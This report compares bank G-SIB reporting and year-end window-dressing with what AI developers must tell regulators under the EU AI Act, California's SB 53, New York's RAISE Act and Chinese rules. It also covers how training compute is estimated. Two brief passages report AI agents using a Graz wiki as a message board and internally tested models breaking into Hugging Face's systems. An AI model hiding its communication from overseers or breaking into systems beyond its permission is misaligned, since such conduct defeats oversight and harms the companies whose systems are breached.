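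The Committee reports that these differences have typically been too small to move any bank into another bucket. That is reassuring about the errors the review finds, but it is little evidence about those it misses. It is also partly because the buckets are wide. If a bank is in the middle of one, its score can be wrong by 40 points without changing its surcharge.

Errors can also come to light after the Committee has published its results. The Basel Committee's *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024* (2025) first appeared on 23 October 2025. One jurisdiction then sent corrected data, which changed the global average for the effect of the Committee's final rules on large banks' capital requirements, and the Committee republished the results on 18 November. This separate exercise has no bearing on G-SIB designation, but its data reach the Committee by a similar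 route.

In the G-SIB exercise, one bank's restatement also changes other banks' scores, because it changes the denominator used to calculate them all. The Committee therefore needs a cutoff date for corrections. Without one, banks near a threshold could never be certain of their surcharge.

### How a bank shrinks for the year-end

All of these checks compare a reported figure with the bank's actual position on the reporting date. Window-dressing changes the position itself, so the figure is correct and passes them. The practice is also generally legal, because a bank may decline business in December for any reason.

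Derivatives are the easiest figure for a bank to shrink because the indicator counts their face value, most of which never changes hands. In an interest-rate swap, for example, two parties exchange interest payments calculated on, say, €1 billion, but neither pays the other the €1 billion. If a bank and a competitor have two such swaps that exactly offset each other, they can cancel both. The bank's exposure to interest rates stays the same, but its reported derivatives fall by €2 billion. This is known as compression, and dealers do it in large groups with thousands of contracts at once.

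Compression is useful, and regulators have encouraged it, because fewer contracts are easier to unwind if a dealer fails. It becomes window-dressing when a bank delays it until December and lets the book grow again from January. A bank can also postpone new trades by a few days, or offer clients worse prices on contracts that would still be open on 31 December.

In a repurchase agreement, or repo, one party sells securities and agrees to buy them back shortly afterwards at a slightly higher price, which makes it a short loan with the securities as collateral. A bank might borrow €50 billion this way from money-market funds and lend the same amount to hedge funds, keeping a small margin. The lending adds €50 billion to the bank's total exposures, which raises its final score by about 0.9 points using the end-2024 denominators. Many of the loans last only a day or a week, so the bank can let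 them run out on 30 December, repay what it borrowed, and start again in the new year.

The hedge funds then need to find cash elsewhere while other banks are shrinking too. A-Team Insight, a news service for financial-technology professionals, reported that the Committee objected to window-dressing partly for this reason. The Committee thought the practice could disrupt financial markets and undermine the purpose of its standards.

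Window-dressing at year-end doesn't work on every indicator. Payments, underwriting and trading volume, which together carry 13.3% of the weight, are totals for the whole year, so cutting activity in the last week barely affects them. The other 86.7% depends on what the bank holds on one day. Like the yearly totals, training compute accumulates over a whole run, so a developer hoping to stay under a threshold has to use another method.

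A bank's gain from cutting its derivatives at year-end also depends on what its competitors do. If every bank in the sample cut its derivatives by 10%, their shares and scores would stay the same. But if one bank kept €20 trillion of derivatives while all the others cut theirs by 10%, its share would rise and those derivatives would count for 20.6 points instead of 18.6. Two extra points can push a bank over a threshold, so even a bank with no wish to flatter its figures has a reason to make the same cut.

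American G-SIBs have a more direct incentive to lower their figures. The second of the Federal Reserve's two calculations uses fixed numbers instead of sample totals, so a bank that cuts its derivatives by 10% lowers the derivatives part of its score by 10%, whatever other banks do. These banks file the FR Y-15 every quarter, but the Federal Reserve uses the figures for 31 December to calculate the surcharge. A G-SIB that falls short of its buffer faces limits on dividends and discretionary bonuses, so its managers have a personal interest in the surcharge.

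### What the studies found

A bank's figures can fall in December for reasons other than window-dressing to reduce its G-SIB surcharge. Clients trade less over the holidays. Some European countries tax banks on their year-end balance sheets, and investors also look at the year-end leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures. Researchers have to separate these effects from that of the surcharge.

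Researchers usually compare banks that have a surcharge at stake with banks that don't. Suppose derivatives fall by 6% in December at the first group and by 3% at the second. The quiet season and the year-end accounts affect both groups, so the researcher attributes the extra 3 percentage points to the surcharge. This estimate may be too high, because G-SIBs do more business with hedge funds and other dealers than smaller banks do, and that business may slow down more in December for reasons unrelated to the surcharge.

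The Basel Committee's researchers similarly attributed around half of the year-end contraction they observed to window-dressing by G-SIBs, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. The Committee described the adjustments as sizeable, particularly in derivatives. The other half of the contraction would have different causes, so a supervisor who sees one bank's derivatives drop in December can't be sure that window-dressing is the reason.

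Earlier studies of European banks reached similar conclusions. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a 2019 European Central Bank working paper by Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow, found that systemically important banks reduced a range of activities at year-end and so lowered their capital requirements. The reduction was larger at banks with more to gain and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. This is the most persuasive part of the study, because a holiday slowdown would not depend on how much capital a bank could save. The economists also warned that the practice distorts the ranking of banks and makes them look less important than they are. *Is Window Dressing by Banks Systemically Important?*, a 2021 Bank for International Settlements paper by Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, also found that window-dressing lowered the scores of systemically important banks in the EU.

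In *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, the Federal Reserve economists Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that the banks do this mainly by cutting the face value of their derivatives in the fourth quarter. Anyone can look for the same pattern in the quarterly FR Y-15 returns, but the Basel Committee's data cannot show a dip that recurs every December because they are yearly.

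The *Joint Response to BCBS G-SIB Window Dressing Consultation* (2024), from three financial industry trade bodies, argued that the concern about window-dressing was "not founded on robust evidence". The three were the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which represents the derivatives industry, the Global Financial Markets Association and the Institute of International Finance. They offered their comments as a way to get better data over the financial year.

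They have a point about any single figure. The share of the contraction that researchers attribute to the surcharge depends on which banks they choose for comparison, and the month-end values come partly from lines reported on a best-efforts basis. But across several datasets, the falls are larger where the reward is larger, and that pattern is harder to explain away. The case for averaging also doesn't depend on proving a motive. If a bank is smaller on 31 December than in the rest of the year, for whatever reason, a score based on that day understates how much damage its failure would probably do.

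### What averaging does to a dip

A hypothetical bank has €40 trillion of derivatives for almost the whole year, cuts them to €34 trillion for ten working days in the second half of December, and then lets them grow back. The table shows what it would report under four rules and how many points the derivatives would add to its final score. The scores all use the end-2024 denominator, and the year is assumed to have 250 working days.

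| Rule | Reported (€ trillion) | Points | Hidden (€ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 34.0 | 31.7 | 6.0 |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 38.5 | 35.9 | 1.5 |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 39.5 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| Average of all working days | 39.8 | 37.0 | 0.2 |

Without the dip, the derivatives would add 37.3 points. Under the present rule, the bank lowers its score by 5.6 points by turning away business for two weeks. With month-end averages, doing so would lower the score by only half a point, and the bank probably wouldn't do it.

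But a bank could respond to month-end averages by shrinking at the end of every month. It would then report €34 trillion again, because every measurement would fall on a day when it was small. Under a daily average, the same 12 dips, covering 120 of the 250 working days, would lower the reported figure only to €37.1 trillion. Some reduction would be fair, because the bank really would have been smaller for nearly half the year.

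Cutting positions at the end of every month would be expensive. Clients would move to a bank that stays open at month-end, and traders would have to rebuild the book each month. Month-end averages therefore remove most of the incentive, though a bank could still, in principle, shrink its positions for every measurement date. This is easier with repo than with derivatives, since a bank can let overnight loans lapse and renew them the next day at little cost. There is therefore a sensible case for measuring repo daily and derivatives monthly.

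### The reforms and their cost

In its 2024 consultation, the Basel Committee considered averages of quarter-end, month-end and daily values and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. In comments the magazine published, Giles Edwards of S&P Global Ratings described the Committee as fed up with banks' attempts to obscure their importance. The Committee adopted the final amendments on 16 October 2026.

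The main practical objection to frequent measurement is the work it takes. A bank usually knows its cash and securities every day because it needs to fund them. It has less reason to calculate the face value of all its derivatives daily in the form the template requires, with trades inside the group removed and every counterparty in the right class. Dealers measure the risk of their derivatives daily, but risk is a different measure from face value. Monthly values would spare them much of the work and, as the table shows, lose little.

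Banks with weak data systems have the most work to do to produce averages, but BCBS 239 has required G-SIBs to be able to assemble accurate risk data quickly since 2016. A G-SIB that says it can't produce an average without a large new project may well be telling the truth, but if so, it has not met that earlier obligation. The cost objection is stronger for a bank in the sample that scores 60 and has no prospect of designation. Supervisors need its figures for the denominators, but it has nothing to gain from window-dressing.

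Bank reporting already uses averages in some places. Since 2023 the Basel rules have required large banks to publish a leverage ratio that uses daily averages for repo and similar lending. The Basel Committee made this change because of window-dressing at quarter-ends. In the United States, the short-term wholesale funding part of the capital surcharge for systemic banks also uses an average.

In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed that G-SIBs report an annual average for certain indicators that now depend on a single date. The proposal replaces one from 2023, which the Federal Reserve is withdrawing. Comments on the new proposal closed on 18 June.

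When American banks report averages in dollars, the Federal Reserve has to choose an exchange rate for converting the Committee's sample totals, which are in euros. A bank with an average of $11 trillion on an indicator whose sample total is €100 trillion would score 1,000 if the Federal Reserve converted the total at an average rate for the year of $1.10 per euro, and 917 if it used a year-end rate of $1.20. The average rate is the natural choice because the bank's figure is also an average.

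A bank's figure and the sample total it is divided by also have to cover the same period. If American banks reported averages while the sample totals still used year-end values, only the totals would include the year-end dip, and the American banks' scores would be too high. The Basel amendments therefore matter to the United States, whatever their effect elsewhere.

The Federal Reserve also wants to change what a bank gains by window-dressing. At present an American G-SIB's surcharge under the second method jumps by half a percentage point at each threshold, and the proposal would make these jumps smaller. If the surcharge instead rose evenly by half a percentage point over every 100 points of score, the bank with €700 billion of risk-weighted assets would save €70 million of capital by lowering its score two points, wherever it stood. Under the present steps, the same reduction saves €3.5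 billion if it takes the bank below a threshold and nothing otherwise. A smooth surcharge removes the large incentive for banks near a threshold but leaves every bank a small reason to shrink in December, so it works best together with averages.

Another proposed change addresses a flaw that can lower a bank's score without any window-dressing. The Federal Reserve now divides a bank's average short-term wholesale funding by its average risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of such funding and $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets scores 70. If its risk-weighted assets grow to $1.25 trillion while the funding stays the same, its score falls to 56 even though it has taken on more risk. The Federal Reserve proposes to drop the division and use the amount of funding itself.

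These changes are not yet in force. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected a vote on the Federal Reserve's wider capital rules before the end of the year. According to EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve expects to finish both those rules and the separate surcharge rule shortly, but has given no date. Until then, only the derivatives an American bank holds on 31 December count towards its surcharge.

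## What AI developers must tell regulators

AI developers mostly report to regulators when something happens, such as a model passing a compute threshold, going on the market or causing a serious incident. They have no yearly form like the bank template. Regulators get the rest of the information only if they ask for it.

### When a developer must notify the Commission

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day its model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of the day it learns that the model will. Developers usually learn this before the model passes the threshold. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) reasons that because developers reserve computing power well in advance, they should estimate a model's total compute before starting the large pre-training run, the first long stage of training, which gives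 the model its general abilities. A developer planning a model that will take 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train would therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins, perhaps many months before anyone can use the model.

A developer that expects to use 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP doesn't have to notify yet. But it must track its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, because later training adds to the total. If training after release brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer has to notify then.

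A company that modifies someone else's model may also have to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original. If the original has systemic risk and took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that uses more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it becomes responsible for the modified model and must notify the Commission. Very few companies modify models on that scale.

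The guidelines also count everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the developer sells the results over several years under different names. A count of notifications would therefore be closer to a count of pre-training runs than of products.

The G-SIB list relies on figures that are nearly a year old, whereas a developer has to notify the Commission of a model before training it. The early figure is therefore only a forecast. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to send the actual total when training ends, so the Commission has to look for it in other documents or ask the developer for it.

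### What the notification contains

The European Commission asks developers for evidence that a model meets the condition, in particular the estimated compute to two significant figures (such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP) and a description of how they made the estimate, including any approximations.

Two significant figures are quite precise. A reported 2.3 covers values from 2.25 to 2.35, a range about 4% wide. The real uncertainty may be larger when a developer has had to approximate, so the description of the method matters.

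Developers send their notifications through EU SEND, a secure platform for confidential documents. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they must use the same platform for incident reports, safety reports and requests for reassessment. The AI Office offers practical guidance to developers that need to notify.

A notification can therefore consist of one number and an explanation. It doesn't have to include the number of users, and it needs test results only if the developer wants to contest the classification.

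### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

A developer may argue in its notification that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The usual argument would be that the model is much less capable than the most advanced ones. The developer has to supply the evidence, including benchmark results. If training isn't finished, the developer can forecast those results from the performance of smaller models.

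The European Commission strongly advises developers to add any other information relevant to the model's abilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters and training methods. It then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of success than one whose model used 9 × 10^25.

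Safety measures don't exempt a model from the classification. If a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the Commission treats it as a model with systemic risk even if the developer has trained it to refuse such requests. That training counts only towards the developer's duty to reduce the risk. The Basel Committee's scores likewise don't measure how cautiously a bank is run.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the developer's obligations, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the developer. If it accepts them, the extra obligations end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

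The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should become easier to exempt over time, even if the compute threshold doesn't change.

Under this procedure, the Commission may receive the most information about the models that matter least. A developer that accepts its model's classification can send one figure and the method used to calculate it, while a developer that contests the classification will probably send benchmark results, a parameter count and details of its training.

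### Designation and reassessment

If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the developer. Under Annex XIII, it can also designate a model below the threshold. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

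The Commission has also set up ways to learn about models that developers have not notified it about. Employees can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can report its developer. An employee who has seen the compute budget may be the only independent check on a developer's compute figure just below 10^25.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

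An AI model keeps its systemic-risk status until the developer or the Commission acts, whereas the Basel Committee recalculates every bank's score each year without banks having to ask. A model that qualified through its training compute can't later fall below the threshold, because that compute only accumulates.

### The public list and the threshold review

As of early December 2026, the list of systemic-risk models required by Article 52 does not appear to be public. The rules on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article sets no date for the first list.

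Outsiders therefore can't see which models developers have notified the Commission about, whether any developer has successfully contested a classification, or whether the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII. The closest public substitute is the list of companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. That chapter concerns only models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't identify which models each company has.

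Early notification may make the list harder to publish. If the Commission added every model as soon as its developer gave notice, competitors could see which large models were still in training. The Commission could avoid this by adding each model on the day it goes on the market.

The Commission's review of the compute threshold has not led to a change so far. The Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), coordinated a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 to study when a model might pose systemic risk. The JRC (2025) published six reports from this work, including one on compute thresholds.

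The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July 2026, postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the notification procedure in Article 52, according to the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

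### The form that comes closest to a template

Annex XI of the Act sets out the technical documentation that every developer of a general-purpose model must keep. The first part applies to all of these models unless an open-source exemption covers them, and includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, training data, training compute, training time and energy consumption. The second part applies only to models with systemic risk, and covers the developer's evaluations, its adversarial testing (attempts to make the model misbehave) and how the model's components fit together.

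Annex XI lists topics but doesn't give a layout. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary and was drafted by independent experts for the Commission, turns the first part of the annex into a Model Documentation Form with fixed fields. The form has separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities, and companies that build products on the model. A mark in a column means that group may receive the item.

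Developers record some figures on the form both precisely and roughly, so they can give the precise figure to one reader and the rough one to another. They record the number of parameters to two significant figures and as a size range, and training compute to two significant figures and as an order of magnitude. A reader who sees only the order of magnitude can't tell 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP from 4 × 10^25. Companies that build on the model don't receive a compute figure, but they do receive the acceptable-use policy and the technical details they need to connect to the model.

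This form is the AI document that most resembles the bank workbook, since it has named fields, units and some rules on precision. But developers don't normally file it. They keep it up to date, store old versions for ten years after the model's release, and give the AI Office the relevant items on request. National authorities must request items through the AI Office. Only companies building on the model receive their part of the form without a formal demand from a regulator.

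The AI Office would have to request the forms before it could compare the same line across many developers, as reviewers do with bank returns. It would also find gaps, because some developers haven't signed the code's transparency chapter. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code, while Meta had not and X had signed only the safety chapter. A company that hasn't signed the transparency chapter must still keep the Annex XI documentation, but can organise it as it likes.

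The form has no field for user numbers, although they are among the Annex XIII criteria. The Commission would have to request them separately before designating a model for its reach. Evaluation results aren't in the form either, because the code covers them in its safety chapter.

### The safety Model Report

Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit risks across all its models. It then writes a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. According to Steptoe's summary of the code, the developer must create this report before putting the model on the market, submit it to the AI Office and keep it current.

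The Model Report describes the model and how the developer expects it to behave. It explains how the developer identified and analysed the risks, what the evaluations found, which safety measures the developer took and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. Under the code, a developer should generally update the report for its most capable model at least every six months, which is the closest thing in the EU system to regular reporting.

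The AI Office receives this report without having to ask, so it probably learns more from it than from the notification. But the code lets developers choose many of their own tests. One developer might report that its model solved 62% of a set of hacking exercises, and another that outside experts found no serious increase in risk. Even if both reports were accurate and complete, the AI Office couldn't tell from them which model was more capable.

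Reports of serious incidents have a more standard format. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* describes a Commission template intended to make the reports consistent. The code's deadlines for a first report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Incident reports may reveal a great deal about one model but are a poor way to compare models, because a developer that monitors its systems closely will find more incidents.

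### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists its main powers. It can demand documents and information under Article 91, and test a model itself or have others test it under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can order a developer to reduce risks, restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before such an order, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

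Testing could give the Commission evidence that doesn't come from the developer. The Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it has received aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The detailed rules are in an implementing regulation. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, according to Sorainen (2026), and it entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The rules cover how developers must give access and how the Commission selects independent experts. In the March draft, as CMS summarised it, access could include a model's source code, its weights (the trained parameters) and the computers it runs on.

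With that access, an evaluator can measure what a model does. Checking its training compute is harder, because the finished model doesn't contain a record of every operation used to make it. The evaluator would also need training logs or other documents.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also impose these fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers to a request, or for refusing access to a model. A developer that gives the wrong compute figure in response to an Article 91 request therefore risks a fine even if its model is safe.

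### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information" and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their safety duties.

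Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of them had not published the required summary of their training data. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a further request, and the company faces a fine if it ignores that one too.

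Accounts differ on who received the requests. A legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Virkkunen declined to name any company, but said some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen likewise reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. The commentary's list is therefore doubtful.

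Those informal talks are still the AI Office's "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which calls them technical compliance dialogues and expects them to intensify. Bank supervisors also rely on regular conversations, but they have the yearly return too. If two developers describe their models in separate meetings, the AI Office may learn a lot about each and still have no figures it can compare.

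Developers have also filed incident reports. In September, the Commission confirmed that it had received one from OpenAI about AI agents that had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall a model in extreme cases. By early December, it did not appear to have recalled a model or fined a model developer.

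The Commission focused first on security practices and missing copyright documents, where it had a specific concern. None of the publicly described requests was a survey of compute, users or evaluation results. That order is sensible given the limited staff. Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more. A common form would save them some time, because 30 companies would answer the same question in the same format.

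### Models that a developer never releases

The EU duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. 虎嗅网 argues that this leaves a gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 虎嗅网 questions whether the Act's duties clearly covered models still being tested internally.

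The European Commission's guidelines narrow the gap. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run and expects developers to manage its risks from then on. It also counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service the company provides to others. But the guidelines aren't legally binding, and a model that a company trains and uses purely for its own research could still fall outside the rules. If so, the EU would have no compute figure for it, however large the training run was.

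### California

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers some of that internal use. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model" using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other major modifications. Most of the duties fall only on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

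California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's. A developer would have to notify the European Commission of a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but that model wouldn't bring the developer under the Californian law.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must review the framework every year. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses and a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter version of this report.

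Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

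A developer doesn't have to notify California when it passes the threshold of 10^26 operations, and the transparency report has no field for compute. The state can learn from a public report that a developer regards its model as covered, but not by how much the model exceeds the threshold. If a developer wrongly believes it is below the threshold, it files nothing, and California has no register that would show the omission.

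The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. For a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, that is about 0.2% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% in the EU. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to test models.

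### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined large developers by how much they spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, and the state enacted those amendments in March 2026. They brought the Act close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue and similar duties to publish a framework and transparency reports.

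New York is stricter about incidents. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it has occurred. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill.

The amendments also create an office for AI oversight within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises banks and insurers licensed in New York. Large developers must give the office a statement of their names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. The office can make rules, and it charges developers for its costs. The department already does similar work. It requires banks to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, and its examiners know how to test whether a company's controls produce reliable information.

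The ownership statement fills one gap in the Californian system by giving the regulator a register of the companies that consider themselves covered. But it doesn't include compute, user numbers or evaluation results, so the regulator won't have figures for ranking these large developers.

The federal government could challenge both state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

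### The federal survey that never started

The United States came closer to a bank-style return in October 2023, when then-President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report to the federal government. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

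In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning this into a quarterly survey. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it had carried out a covered activity or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. For the next seven quarters, the company would have had to report any changes or confirm that there were none. The bureau expected the survey to cover no more than 15 companies at first.

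Like the "Confirmed zero" menu in the bank workbook, that last requirement would have let a regulator distinguish a developer with nothing to report from one that had failed to report. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau finalized the rule, and the quarterly survey never began.

### China's filings

China uses a different trigger, which is the service's public role. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A small model can therefore need a filing that a large research model may not need.

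A 2024 technical standard sets unusually specific tests for the filing. Companies are to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The standard mainly covers unlawful or politically sensitive content, so the result doesn't measure how capable or dangerous a model is. But the standard shows that a regulator can prescribe the sample size and pass mark for an AI evaluation.

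The Cyberspace Administration of China also publishes the names of the services and companies that have completed the process. It counted 302 services by the end of 2024. The public entries don't include compute or test scores.

### How the duties compare with the bank template

| | Bank template | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exposures above €200 billion, or G-SIB status the year before | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, actual or expected, or designation by the Commission | Training compute above 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Training compute above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
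| Frequency | Every year | One notification per model; Model Report at release, with updates; incidents as they happen | At each release; internal-use risk summaries about every three months; incidents within 15 days | At each release; ownership statement every two years; incidents within 72 hours |
| Fields | 13 indicators and the lines behind them | Compute and estimation method in the notification; Model Documentation Form on request; mostly text in the Model Report | Mostly text; no field for compute or user numbers | Ownership and contact details; otherwise mostly text |
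| Common definitions | Detailed instructions for every cell | Guidelines for compute; no common set of evaluations | Definitions of the thresholds and of incidents | Definitions of the thresholds and of incidents |
| Checking | Automatic checks, national supervisors and a yearly joint review | AI Office can demand documents and test models | Attorney general can sue; no power for the receiving office to test models | Attorney general can sue; an office in the financial regulator oversees filings |
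| Publication | All 13 values for each bank | List of models required, but apparently not yet public | Frameworks and transparency reports | Frameworks and transparency reports |

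## Training compute as a reported figure

A developer normally calculates a model's training compute instead of measuring it, starting either from the chips used or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Both calculations are short, but deciding what to include and finding evidence for the inputs are hard.

### What counts towards the total

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute used for pre-training, any later fine-tuning, and generating synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish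 from other public text.

A developer that merges the weights of existing models, or starts training from weights it already has, must include the compute that produced those weights. Merging two models trained with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP each therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, although each original model was below it.

Developers may leave out the compute they spend on:

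- testing a model, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- research whose only product is what the staff learned from it;
- training a "parent" model whose answers they then use to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores another model's answers;
- repeating calculations during training to save memory.

Whether work is counted can depend on whether the developer keeps any of the output. A developer that generates a billion samples and keeps a tenth of them counts the compute used to generate all of them, but if it discards the whole batch as useless, it counts none of that compute because the batch was a failed experiment.

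A model can also have two correct compute totals. The Commission counts only the operations that directly contribute to adjusting a model's parameters when it decides whether the model is general-purpose, but uses the wider count when it decides whether the model has systemic risk. A reporting template would need a separate field for each total, or at least a label identifying which one is reported.

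Because developers have to work out the total before pre-training starts, the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer reports 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true total can be between about 4.3 and 8.1 × 10^25. An estimate of 0.8 × 10^25 is acceptable for a model that actually uses 1.04 × 10^25, so a developer can honestly conclude that a model will stay below the 10^25 threshold and still cross it. The developer must also document its assumptions and how uncertain they are.

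### Counting from the hardware

Suppose a developer trains a fictional model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the peak speed and the utilisation:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

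Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Large training runs typically reach around 30–50%, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models.

If utilisation was 30% instead of 40%, the total is a quarter lower, at 4.7 × 10^25, which is still far above the EU threshold. But if the same chips had trained a smaller model for only 18 days, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation and 0.93 × 10^25 at 30%. The developer would have to notify the Commission at 40% but not at 30%, and outsiders can't see the utilisation figure.

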